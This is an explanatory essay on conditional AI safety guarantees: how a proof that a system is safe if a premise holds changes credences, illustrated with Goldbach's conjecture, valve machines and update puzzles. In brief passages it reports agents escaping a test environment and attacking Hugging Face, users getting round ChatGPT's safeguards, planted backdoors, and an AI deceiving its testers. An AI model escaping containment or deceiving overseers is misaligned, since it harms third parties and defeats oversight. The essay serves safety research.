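# Conditional safety guarantees: what a proof that safety follows from an unproven premise achieves

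## What it means to prove a system safe on a premise

A conditional safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system is safe if some other, still unproven statement is true. Mathematicians have long assumed conjectures, derived what would follow from them, and published the results with the assumptions clearly stated. Such proofs interest AI safety researchers because nobody has proved outright that a powerful AI system is safe, and a proof that rests on a very believable premise might be nearly as good.

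The idea came up in a short exchange on the forum LessWrong, under DragonGod's post *Why Theorems? A Brief Defence*. A commenter, harfe, thought that researchers could manage without a complete formal proof of safety, since other kinds of high confidence might be enough. For example, harfe would be comfortable turning on an AI that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. It goes back to a letter that Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler in 1742. As Lynch recounts in *Goldbach's Conjecture* (2020), Goldbach proposed that every integer above 2 is the sum of three primes (people then counted 1 as a prime), and Euler answered that this would follow from the statement about even numbers. Euler's reply was therefore a conditional theorem. Its premise is still unproven, according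 to the November 2026 update of a page on the blog Explaining Science (2019), although computers have searched as far as four quintillion without finding an exception.

DragonGod replied that harfe had described the kind of formal argument the post was defending, a theorem of the form "X implies that this system is existentially safe", meaning that it will not cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. DragonGod added that such theorems are most useful when confidence in X is well above the prior confidence that the system is safe. Goldbach's conjecture meets this condition about as well as any unproved statement could, because few mathematicians seriously doubt it. Nobody could be as confident that a powerful AI that has never run will behave well.

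### Premise, safety claim and proof

In DragonGod's formula, X is the premise, the unproved statement from which the proof derives safety. The conclusion, S, is the safety claim, which must be stated exactly. For a piece of software, S might be that no input makes the program send a command outside a permitted list, however long it runs. The specification is the formal definition of safety, here the list and the rule that the program may send only commands on it. A proof is a finite chain of steps, each following by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps, so a reader or a proof-checking program such as Lean can check it line by line.

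A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Doubt is 1 minus the credence, so a credence of 0.99 leaves a doubt of 0.01. A prior is the credence someone has in a statement before learning of the proof. DragonGod's remark compares the credence in X with the prior in S.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, write the safety of a program as a statement about every *w*, where *w* is an input together with a number of steps: running the program on that input for that many steps produces no violation. A single *w* that does produce a violation, called an exploit, refutes the statement, but no finite list of passed tests proves it, because the next input might be an exploit. Logicians call statements of this form Π₁. Goldbach's conjecture is another example, with even numbers in place of inputs. If it is false, a finite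 search will eventually find a counterexample, but no amount of searching will show that it is true.

Kang and Kim give the example of a breach in July 2026, when agents running on an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand, but the agents escaped by chaining several previously unknown vulnerabilities, so the safety claim was false even if every test result was accurate.

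Kang and Kim call a statement "assured" when someone has derived it in a consistent formal system fixed in advance, so assurance in this sense has no degrees. A conditional guarantee therefore assures the implication from the premise X to the safety claim S, but not S itself. People can still have a credence in S, and how high it can reasonably be depends largely on their credence in X.

The proof system must be fixed in advance here too, because anyone free to add axioms afterwards could add S itself and prove the system safe in one line. Kang and Kim use the term "mere derivation" for a derivation that works only because someone treated a sweeping assumption about the data as an axiom, for instance that all the data are independent draws from one unchanging source. A conditional guarantee may rest on such an assumption, but the assumption stays in the statement of the theorem, as X, where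 readers can see it and decide whether to believe it.

### "If" and "if and only if"

harfe's example uses "if and only if", but DragonGod's formula uses "implies", which keeps only one of the two directions.

Suppose a program controls the valve on a tank of poisonous gas. It goes through the even numbers in order, starting at 4, and looks for two primes that add up to each. It keeps the valve shut as long as it finds a pair, and opens it at the first number that has none. Assume that the machine has unlimited time and memory and never breaks down, and call it safe if the valve never opens. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, every even number from 4 onward has such a pair, so the valve stays shut. If the conjecture is false, the program eventually reaches the smallest even number without a pair, and the gas escapes. So the machine is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

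Suppose an engineer adds a second lock to the valve. The lock probably works, but nobody has proved anything about it. This leaves only "if X then S". Goldbach's conjecture still implies that the system is safe, but safety no longer implies the conjecture, because the lock might hold even if the program tries to open the valve.

The two guarantees differ when X is false. A theorem with the plain "if" then leaves open whether the system is safe, while a theorem with "if and only if" implies that it is unsafe. It is easy to confuse the two and conclude from a plain "if" theorem that the system is dangerous when X fails, which would be a mistake for the machine with two locks.

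For someone who only wants safety, the "only if" half is unwelcome, because it means the system is bound to fail if X is false. It does make the credence in S equal to the credence in X, whereas a plain "if" only makes it at least as high. But any proof that the valve on the single-lock machine never opens would also prove Goldbach's conjecture, so proving safety can't be easier than proving the conjecture. With the second lock in place, there might be an easier proof of safety, such as a proof that the lock always holds.

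Most safety theorems probably prove only that a system is safe if some premise X holds. Designers want that result, but they have little reason to also prove that disaster follows if X is false.

### Theorems without a premise

The conclusion S of an unconditional theorem follows from the axioms alone, without a premise X, so anyone who accepts the axioms and the proof has to accept S. A conditional theorem becomes unconditional when someone proves X, which is then called a discharged premise.

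This happened to many theorems in number theory in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, bears closely on how the prime numbers are spread out. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, many other results held only on the assumption that it was true. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis, then Y" became plain theorems that Y, with no change to their proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the people who checked Alpöge's code confirmed not only that it ran, but also that the statement it proves is the original hypothesis and that the proof uses no additional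 unproven assumptions. If it had used one, the result would have been another conditional theorem.

A premise can also become unnecessary when someone finds a proof that doesn't use it. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is weaker than Goldbach's conjecture, which implies it because a prime has exactly one prime factor. Mangerel's proof assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a wider family of functions. In September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, a team working with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the statement for all even numbers above 2 without assuming the hypothesis, and the proof passed Lean's check. The new proof established Mangerel's conclusion without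 settling his premise.

### Probability bounds and informal arguments

Much of the work on provable AI safety aims for quantitative conclusions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing a system with a specification, a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings) and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof that covers all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation or, if such a bound is out of reach, an estimate of one that converges as the verifier gets more computing power. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) briefly draws a similar distinction between systems guaranteed to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

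A conditional guarantee whose premise has a credence of 1 − *p* differs from a bound of the form "harm has probability at most *p*", though the two can look alike. A bound is usually about events that vary from one occasion to the next, such as a sensor that fails once in a million uses. Goldbach's conjecture is already true or false, and a credence in it measures only what people don't know. The difference matters in practice when there are many copies of a system. If each of a million machines has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, we should expect about one failure. If a million single-lock valve machines all depend on Goldbach's conjecture, and the doubt about the conjecture is one in a million, then almost certainly none of them will ever fail, but if the conjecture is false, all of them will.

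A bound on the probability of failure can also depend on a premise. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/*n*. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². When *n* is 1,000, that bound is one in a million. Without the assumption of independence, the bound is only one in a thousand. Independence is the premise X in this theorem, and the conclusion bounds a probability instead of stating outright that the system is safe.

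An informal argument from assumptions is looser than a conditional guarantee. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene, and we conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this may stop being true if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. One could write the argument as "if other drivers behave as before, the car is safe", which resembles a conditional guarantee. But nobody has listed everything else that would have to stay the same, and the step from the test miles to the conclusion is a judgement on which competent people may differ. In a conditional guarantee, a proof connects the premise X to the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt X or doubt that the theorem describes the real machine.

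### Why anyone wants theorems about AI

DragonGod's post starts with the requirements for an argument that a powerful AI is safe. The argument should still hold when the system becomes more capable, and in situations far from anything in its training. It should carry over to any successors the system helps to build. Because a failure might be irreversible, it should support very high confidence after accounting for every source of error. DragonGod was less sure whether the argument also had to hold under deliberate attempts to break the system.

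Theorems are attractive because they generalise to anything that satisfies their premises. A theorem about all inputs covers the ones no tester has thought of, and if system size is a variable in the theorem, the conclusion covers larger systems too. DragonGod noted that this depends on the premises describing the real world well, and called that a non-trivial assumption.

Testing also has a poor record. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They also cite work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. A malicious developer could plant one so that finding it without knowing the trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher. They draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil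 engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports theory in general better than it supports proofs in particular, since much of what engineers learned about bridges was never stated as a theorem.

In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) argues that trying to prevent harm is not enough against an adversary with superhuman intelligence. "Provable" should therefore mean that the laws of physics rule the harm out, rather than that the case for safety would persuade a judge. Such a proof still rests on the premise that the laws it uses are the real ones. The approach that Dalrymple (2023) proposed in *Mathematics for Safe AI* for ARIA, a British government research agency, also rests on a premise about the world. It combines mathematical proofs with scientific models, so the proofs can be only as good as the models.

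One commenter on DragonGod's post objected that something always happens in reality that the theorems left out, and that researchers should focus on making AI development a process of repeated trial and correction. DragonGod partly agreed, saying that theorems matter less where AI improves slowly and each generation yields plenty of data about the next, and matter most if there will be only one or a few attempts. In a parallel discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sceptic could think of no field of security in which theorem-proving was much help. Someone replied that proofs are routine in cryptography, but added that proofs about deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, had largely been a failure.

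The cryptographic example is apt because most of those proofs are conditional. They assume that certain computations are too hard for anyone to carry out, and people still trust their savings to systems that depend on them. Whether an AI developer could reasonably rely on a conditional proof depends on how much confidence in S a proof from X gives, which X the developer chooses, and whether anyone can check that X is true before the system is running.

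## How a conditional proof changes the probability of safety

A proof of "if X then S" rules out the case where the premise X is true but the system is unsafe. How much the proof raises the probability of safety depends on how likely that case seemed beforehand.

### Striking out one possibility

Before the proof, let *x* be the credence in X, *s* the credence in S, and *d* the credence that X is true but S is false. These three numbers fix the credence in all four combinations of X and S:

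| Combination | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| X true, system safe | *x* − *d* | (*x* − *d*)/(1 − *d*) |
| X true, system unsafe | *d* | 0 |
| X false, system safe | *s* − *x* + *d* | (*s* − *x* + *d*)/(1 − *d*) |
| X false, system unsafe | 1 − *s* − *d* | (1 − *s* − *d*)/(1 − *d*) |

In the middle column, the first entry is *x* − *d*, the third is *s* − (*x* − *d*), and the fourth is (1 − *s*) − *d*, where 1 − *s* is the probability that safety fails.

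The proof reduces the credence in the second row to zero. The standard way to revise the other credences is conditioning, which divides each of them by their previous total, 1 − *d*, so that they add up to 1 again.

The two rows in which the system is safe had a combined credence of *s*, so

new P(S) = *s*/(1 − *d*).

This is never below *s*, because 1 − *d* is never above 1. X is now true only in the first row, so

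new P(X) = (*x* − *d*)/(1 − *d*).

Proving that X implies safety cannot raise the probability of X, because the proof rules out only cases where X is true and the system is unsafe. If X had probability *x* before the proof and the ruled-out cases had probability *d*, the probability of X falls by *d*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *d*), which cannot be negative.

The proof rules out the possibility that X is true and the system is unsafe, so P(S) is at least P(X). P(S) exceeds P(X) by the probability that the system is safe and X is false.

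If *x* is greater than *s*, there is also a lower limit on the new P(S) that doesn't require knowing *d*. The credence that X and S are both true can't exceed the credence in S, so *x* − *d* is at most *s*, and *d* is at least *x* − *s*. Putting this smallest value of *d* into the formula gives

new P(S) ≥ *s*/(1 − *x* + *s*).

The limit is exact when the system is certain to be unsafe if X is false, as with the single-lock valve machine.

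Someone who saw no connection between X and S before the proof would treat them as independent, which makes *d* equal to *x*(1 − *s*). The fourth row then starts at (1 − *x*)(1 − *s*). Dividing the credence that the system is unsafe by the credence that it is safe gives the odds against safety, which are now

(1 − *x*)(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The odds against safety were (1 − *s*)/*s* before the proof, so the proof multiplies them by the probability that X is false. By the same reasoning, it multiplies the odds in favour of X by *s*.

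### How the premise compares with the prior

Here are four cases in which X and S were independent before the proof:

| P(X) before | P(S) before | P(S) after | P(X) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| 0.999999 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.957 | 0.574 |

In the first case, the proof raises confidence in S nearly to the level of the earlier confidence in X. In the second case, the premise is the same but the system seemed very likely to be unsafe, and the proof raises the probability of safety only to about one half. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely possibilities. In 9,801 of them X is true and the system is unsafe, and the proof rules these out. Of the 199 that remain, 99 have X true and the system safe, 99 have X false and the system unsafe, and one has X false and the system safe, so the system is safe in 100 of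 the 199. The probability is near one half because, before the proof, X was about as unlikely to be false as the system was to be safe, and the proof shows that at least one of the two must be the case.

DragonGod's condition, that confidence in X should be well above the prior confidence in safety, is a good rule of thumb. If *x* is greater than *s*, then *d* must be greater than zero, so the proof must raise the credence in S. But the condition isn't necessary. In the fourth case, the premise is much less credible than the safety claim, and the proof still cuts the doubt about safety from 0.1 to about 0.043. That gain depends on *d*. If the whole 10% chance of danger had come from possibilities where X is false, the proof would have changed nothing.

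The condition is also not enough for high confidence. In the second case *x* is 99 times *s*, and the proof multiplies the credence in safety by 50, but that only raises it to about one half, which is too low to justify switching on a dangerous machine. High confidence depends on how the doubt in X compares with *s*. The lower limit above implies that the new doubt about safety is at most (1 − *x*)/*s*, the doubt in X divided by the prior credence in safety. Someone who starts at *s* = 0.01 can be sure of ending with a doubt of at most one in a thousand only if the doubt in X is about one in 100,000 or less. Goldbach's conjecture might meet that standard, but many premises about the behaviour of a learning system would not.

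When *s* is small, these results barely depend on the assumption that X and S are independent. If X and S can be related in any way, the lower limits for the first three cases are 0.980, 0.500 and 0.9999.

If people already knew that X would make the system safe, *d* was already zero and the formulas leave both credences unchanged. For example, an engineer who has read the single-lock machine's program knows that it opens the valve only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A formal proof of this might reassure the engineer's colleagues, but it gives the engineer no reason to change their own credence in safety. *d* is also zero when X contains S. If X is "this AI will never harm anyone", then "if X then this AI will never harm anyone" is easy to prove, but the proof gives no new reason to think the AI is safe.

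### How a theorem can be news

This calculation conflicts with ordinary probability theory, which requires certainty about every logical truth. The implication from X to S held before anyone proved it, so under that theory *d* would have to be zero from the start, and a proof could then never change anyone's credence.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose it is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, in the sense that the first statement can't be true while the second is false. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, the credence in B is at least as high as the credence in A. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

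Philosophers usually defend the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, crediting Ellery Eells, that a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the customer can also arrange such bets. The customer then loses out of ignorance, which is not a failure of rationality.

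Since Good discussed the problem in 1950, several people have proposed applying the law about implications only once someone has proved the implication. The calculation above does this, since *d* can be positive before the proof and is zero afterwards, but it doesn't determine what *d* should have been before the proof. *Logical Induction* gives a partial answer. It describes an algorithm that treats credences as market prices and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. As the algorithm learns how statements are related, a statement can gain credence because a likely statement implies it, or lose credence because it implies an unlikely one. S gains from the proof in the first way and X loses in the second. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, so nobody will use it to calculate *d* for a real system.

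A second difficulty is that a proof can tell us more than that one combination is impossible. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Albert Einstein produced general relativity, and Einstein took some time to work out that the theory entailed it. Finding this out made the theory more credible. But if X is the theory and S the oddity, then *s* was already about 1 and *d* about 0, so the formulas predict no change in the probability of X. This is an example of the problem of "old evidence". As Kinney (2019) describes it, on an orthodox Bayesian view, evidence that a scientist already knew can't support a new hypothesis, even when the hypothesis turns out to entail it.

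Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience*, responded by treating "the hypothesis entails the evidence" as a statement that a reasoner can doubt and later learn. Learning it can raise the credence in the hypothesis if true hypotheses are more likely than false ones to entail such evidence. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that such approaches cannot solve the problem and that a classical Bayesian solution exists. Even if Howson is right about Mercury, a credence in "X implies S" can carry information about X that *d* leaves out.

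Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* discusses when it is safe to ignore such extra information. In one example, two of three prisoners will die, and prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer names *b*. Ruling out the possibility that *b* survives seems to reduce *a*'s chance of dying from 2/3 to 1/2. But the same reasoning would apply if the jailer named *c*, so *a*'s chance would seem to fall without *a* even needing to ask. The mistake is to ignore how the jailer chooses. If *c* is the survivor, the jailer has to name *b*, but if *a* is the survivor, the jailer could name either *b* or *c*.

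According to a theorem that Grünwald and Halpern take from work by Gill, van der Laan and Robins, ruling out the excluded possibilities and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion is correct if and only if the news was equally likely to arrive in each of the remaining possibilities. For a conditional guarantee, this means the proof must have been equally likely to turn up whether X is true and the system safe, X is false and the system safe, or X is false and the system unsafe. Whether that is plausible depends on where the proof came from.

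### Should a proof lower belief in its premise?

It seems strange that proving a theorem about a machine could make a mathematical conjecture less credible. Sometimes it should, though.

Suppose a machine of unknown design controls a tank of poisonous gas, and a good detector reports that the valve opened during the night. The staff have a credence of 0.01 that it stayed shut. A mathematician then reads the machine's program and proves that the valve stays shut if a certain little-studied conjecture is true. Experts had given the conjecture a credence of 0.99. So either the detector is wrong or the conjecture is false, and before the proof each of these had a credence of about 1%. It seems right that the credence that the valve stayed shut and the credence in the conjecture should both end up close to one half, near the table's second case. If the detector could not be wrong, its report and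 the proof would together refute the conjecture.

Now suppose an engineer starts with the same conjecture and builds a new machine around it, so that the valve can open only at a counterexample. An outsider who knew only that somebody was building a gas machine might have given it a 0.01 chance of being safe, because most such machines leak. The numbers are the same as before, but here the proof is no evidence against the conjecture, because the engineer would have finished the machine and the proof whether or not the conjecture was true.

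Applying the formulas mechanically to this second case leads to absurd results. Suppose the outsider has a credence of 0.999999 in Goldbach's conjecture, or odds of about a million to one, and gives every new machine a 1% chance of being safe, independently of the conjecture and of the other machines. Each proof that a machine is safe if the conjecture is true would then divide the odds by 100. They would fall to about 10,000 to one after one machine, 100 to one after two, and even after three. An engineer could lower people's confidence in any conjecture this way, just by building more machines. And an engineer who knew in January that a machine would be ready in June would be planning to trust the conjecture less in June, without expecting to learn anything about it in the meantime.

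The two cases differ in why the prior was low. For the old machine, it was low because of the detector's report, which is evidence about that particular machine and still counts after the proof. For the new one, it was low because other machines had a poor record, and the proof gives a reason to think that this machine isn't like them. The second case can also arise with an existing system. If there had been no detector, and the staff had been pessimistic about the old machine only because most gas machines leak, then reading the program should have made them more confident in the machine and no less confident in the conjecture.

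If P(X) stays put, the arithmetic changes. The design turns the possibilities in which X is true and the system unsafe into safe ones, instead of striking them out. Their credence, *d*, moves from the second row of the table to the first, and the other rows stay as they were. So

new P(S) = *s* + *d*, and new P(X) = *x*.

This never gives a lower credence in safety than conditioning does, since it exceeds the conditioned value by *d*(1 − *s* − *d*)/(1 − *d*), which is never negative. If X and S were independent, the new doubt about safety is the product of the two old doubts, (1 − *x*)(1 − *s*). The credences in safety for the four cases in the table are then 0.995, 0.9901, 0.999999 and 0.96. The second changes the most, from 50% to 99%.

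This makes DragonGod's condition more plausible. If the proof leaves P(X) unchanged, P(S) ends up at least as high as *x*, however low *s* was. A very credible premise is therefore enough for high confidence when the low prior expressed only general pessimism, but it may not be enough when people have specific reasons to think this system is dangerous. Someone who gives a new AI a 1% chance of being safe because nobody knows how to build safe ones can raise that estimate to at least *x*. If the 1% instead reflects the AI's past attempts to deceive its testers, they should be much more careful and consider whether X is false or the theorem doesn't fit the real system.

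### The dispute over learning an "if"

Philosophers have argued about a closely related question since 1981, when Bas van Fraassen published the Judy Benjamin puzzle. Private Benjamin is lost during a war game in an area that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each half contains a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, so she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. An officer then tells her over the radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area. The question is how likely she should now think it is that she is in Red territory.

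Most people feel that the message has no bearing on whether Judy is in Blue territory, so the credence in Blue should stay at 1/2. Van Fraassen tried a rule that adopts the message while otherwise changing the credences as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. This rule raises the credence in Blue to about 0.533. Van Fraassen defended the shift by imagining a stronger message, that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area. This rules out one of the four equally likely areas. Blue contains two of the remaining three, so its credence rises to 2/3. The formulas above give the same answer. With "Red" as X and "Headquarters area" as S, *x* and *s* are both 1/2, *d* is 1/4, and P(X) falls to 1/3.

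Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that even the stronger message need not lower belief in the "if" part. Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel, outside if it is dry and inside if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have drinks at the hotel. It would be silly for Sarah to conclude that rain has become less likely. For such cases they recommend Adams conditioning, which changes the credence in the "then" part given the "if" part and leaves the credence in the "if" part unchanged. For a conditional guarantee, this rule gives the same result as the formula for a designed system, *s* + *d*.

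They don't recommend it everywhere. Kate thinks that Henry may well have robbed a jeweller, but doubts that Henry could shoot anyone. A police inspector tells Kate that if Henry was the robber, Henry also shot the jeweller. Kate might then give up the belief in the robbery and keep the doubt about the shooting. In a numerical version, Douven and Romeijn start with a credence of 0.8 in the robbery and 0.2 in the shooting, with 0.7 for a robbery without a shooting. The three ways of responding give very different results:

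| Response | Henry robbed | Henry shot |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Conditioning | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Belief in the robbery stays put | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Belief about the shooting stays nearly put | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last row, which uses odds of 50 to 1 instead of certainty, comes from a rule that weights each possibility by how unwilling Kate is to revise it. Applied to safety proofs, it describes someone so sure a system is dangerous that a proof of its safety from X only makes them reject X. Douven and Romeijn suspect that choosing the weights takes skilled judgement, for which there may be no further rule.

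Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, think that ordinary conditioning can handle the hotel example. They see nothing odd in credence in A falling when someone learns only "if A then B". A now implies B, so it is a stronger claim than it seemed, and stronger claims are less likely to be true. Sarah, however, also learns that something unrelated to the weather will keep them from going inside if it rains. Eva and colleagues prove that if she conditions on both pieces of information, and the obstacle is independent of the rain, her credence in rain doesn't change.

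In the engineer's machine, the design plays the role of the wedding party. It guarantees that the valve stays shut if the conjecture is true, and it has no bearing on whether the conjecture is true. So we can leave P(X) unchanged without a new rule of reasoning, as long as what we learn includes the fact about the design. *Learning conditionals*, a reply to a new rule that Justin Khoo proposed in 2022, similarly defends ordinary conditioning, supplementing it with norms for assertion and belief.

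Eva and colleagues' account is less convincing when the link between A and B is less than certain. In their example, a scientist named Lena learns that a hypothesis makes some experimental result very likely. They advise her to trust the hypothesis more if she already expected the result, less if she expected the opposite, and the same amount if she had no opinion. Judy has no opinion about whether she is in a Headquarters area, so her belief in Red would stay at 1/2 whether the odds were 3 to 1 or a million to one, then drop to 1/3 at certainty. That is hard to accept for proofs, because a long proof might contain a mistake, and the difference between nearly complete and complete confidence in it shouldn't matter so much. In *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, Günther and Trpin (2022) reply that the strategy is neither very general nor always rational.

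McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, argues that people should condition on the fact that they received a message, and not just on its content. The wording alone can't settle how to update, because "if X is true, the system is safe" is equivalent to "if the system is unsafe, X is false". Someone who always kept the probability of the "if" part fixed would become more confident of safety after reading the first version but not after reading the second. McCutcheon shows a contradiction of this kind with two messages that both exclude the Red Second Company area, where the rule gives Judy a credence in Blue of 1/2 after one and 3/4 after the other.

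The story behind a message affects how the message should change our probabilities. McCutcheon's example is "if Romeo seduces Helena, they'll be married". If this is true because Romeo is too honourable to seduce anyone he wouldn't marry, a seduction becomes less likely, falling from 1/2 to perhaps 1/4. If it is true because Helena's father is standing by with a shotgun, the probability stays at 1/2. A system designed around X is like the second case, since somebody has arranged for the consequence to follow. When there is no story, McCutcheon recommends an answer between the two extremes, which for Judy's stronger message means a credence in Blue between 1/2 and 2/3.

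A developer who publishes a conditional guarantee should also explain how the proof came about. Readers have little reason to trust the premise X less if the team chose it first and designed the system to depend on it. They have more reason to do so if the team found the implication in a finished system that had been behaving badly. Readers who can't tell which happened can use the result of conditioning, which is the more cautious of the two figures.

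### When the premise is false

Whichever way P(X) moves, all the remaining risk lies in the possibilities where X is false, because the proof has excluded danger where X is true. The total risk is therefore

P(not S) = P(not S | not X) × P(not X),

where the first factor is the credence that the system is unsafe if X is false, and the second is the doubt in X after the proof.

The theorem does not change the first factor. Before the proof it was (1 − *s* − *d*)/(1 − *x*), the fourth row of the table divided by the total for the two rows in which X is false. Conditioning divides both of these by 1 − *d*, so their ratio stays the same, and if P(X) is held fixed, neither changes. The two methods differ only in the second factor, the doubt in X. In the table's second case, the system has a 99% chance of being unsafe if X is false. Conditioning raises the doubt in X from 0.01 to about 0.503, which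 makes the total risk about 0.497. If the doubt stays at 0.01, the total risk is 0.0099.

For the valve machine with a single lock, the first factor is 1, so the risk equals the doubt in X. If that doubt is 0.01, adding a second lock that would hold nine times out of ten if the first one failed reduces the risk to 0.001. A premise ten times less doubtful would reduce the risk by the same amount, but the second lock needs no theorem. The theorem remains true if an engineer removes the second lock because the theorem seems to make it unnecessary, but the risk rises back to 0.01.

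## Several premises, and several guarantees for one system

The theorem about the single-lock valve machine depends on Goldbach's conjecture and on the less obvious assumptions that the machine has unlimited time and memory and never breaks down. Real safety theorems often have more premises. They might assume that a chip carries out its instructions correctly, that messages arrive in order, and that some computation is too hard for an attacker. The proof guarantees safety only if all the premises are true, so a reader needs to know how the doubts about each one combine.

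### Adding up the doubts

The doubt in the conclusion of a valid argument is at most the sum of the doubts in its premises. This result usually goes under the name of the philosopher Ernest Adams, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Suppes first established it in 1966. The proof takes two lines:

1. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, because true premises can't lead to a false conclusion in a valid argument.
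2. So the doubt in the conclusion is at most the probability that at least one premise is false, which is at most the sum of the doubts in the premises.

For a safety theorem with premises X₁ to Xₙ, this means

P(not S) ≤ P(not X₁) + … + P(not Xₙ).

Suppose a proof has ten premises, each with a credence of 0.99. The doubts of 0.01 add up to 0.10, so the theorem guarantees only that the credence in safety is at least 0.90. These must be the credences people hold after learning of the proof, since learning of it can lower their belief in its premises.

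The rule holds however the premises are related. The doubt about safety reaches the full 0.10 if no two premises can fail together and any single failure makes the system unsafe. If the premises are independent, all ten are true with probability 0.904, only slightly above 0.90. If the premises are either all true or all false, the guarantee is 0.99.

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, call a premise essential if the conclusion doesn't follow without it. When every premise is essential, the doubt in the conclusion can be as high as the sum of the premises' doubts, so a hundred essential premises with a doubt of 0.01 each guarantee nothing. For example, in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement that a given ticket will lose has a credence of 0.999. Together the 1,000 statements imply that no ticket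 will win, which is certainly false.

An extra premise often makes a proof easier, but under the rule it lowers the guaranteed credence by the doubt in that premise. Assuming that messages always arrive in order might save an engineer a year of work. If the doubt in that assumption is 0.02, adding it to the ten premises above lowers the guaranteed credence from 0.90 to 0.88. A team that needs 0.95 can accept a total doubt of 0.05, so if its other premises account for 0.04, the doubt in a new one can be at most 0.01. The actual loss may be smaller than the doubt in the new premise, because that premise might fail only when others do, or the system might stay safe without it.

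Redundancy among the premises can lower the bound. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say that they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 answers. Their doubts add up to 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. "At least 600 are Democrats" can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. Adams and Levine's refined rule takes this into account. It divides each premise's doubt by the size of the smallest set of premises that includes it and whose removal breaks the argument, then adds the results. Here that size is 30, so the conclusion's doubt is at most 629 × 0.01/30, or about 0.21.

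If the errors were independent, the doubt would be less than one in a billion. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" when its logic is sound but only an assumption of independence makes the conclusion credible. Some safety arguments are like this. Suppose a machine takes the majority reading of three sensors, and the doubt about each sensor is 0.01. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more are wrong is about 0.0003. Without independence, the refined rule gives only an upper bound of 0.015, which is higher than the 0.01 for a single sensor.

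### Two proofs of the same claim

Now suppose that one proof derives safety from X and a second proof derives it from a different premise, Y. Together they prove "if X or Y, then S", so safety lacks a guarantee only if both premises are false:

P(not S) ≤ P(not X and not Y).

If X and Y each have a credence of 0.9 and are independent, the probability that both are false is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the credence in safety is at least 0.99. If they are fully dependent, so that both are true or both are false, the credence in safety is still at least 0.9. Cryptographers use the same idea in hybrid encryption, which combines two schemes so that an attacker has to break both.

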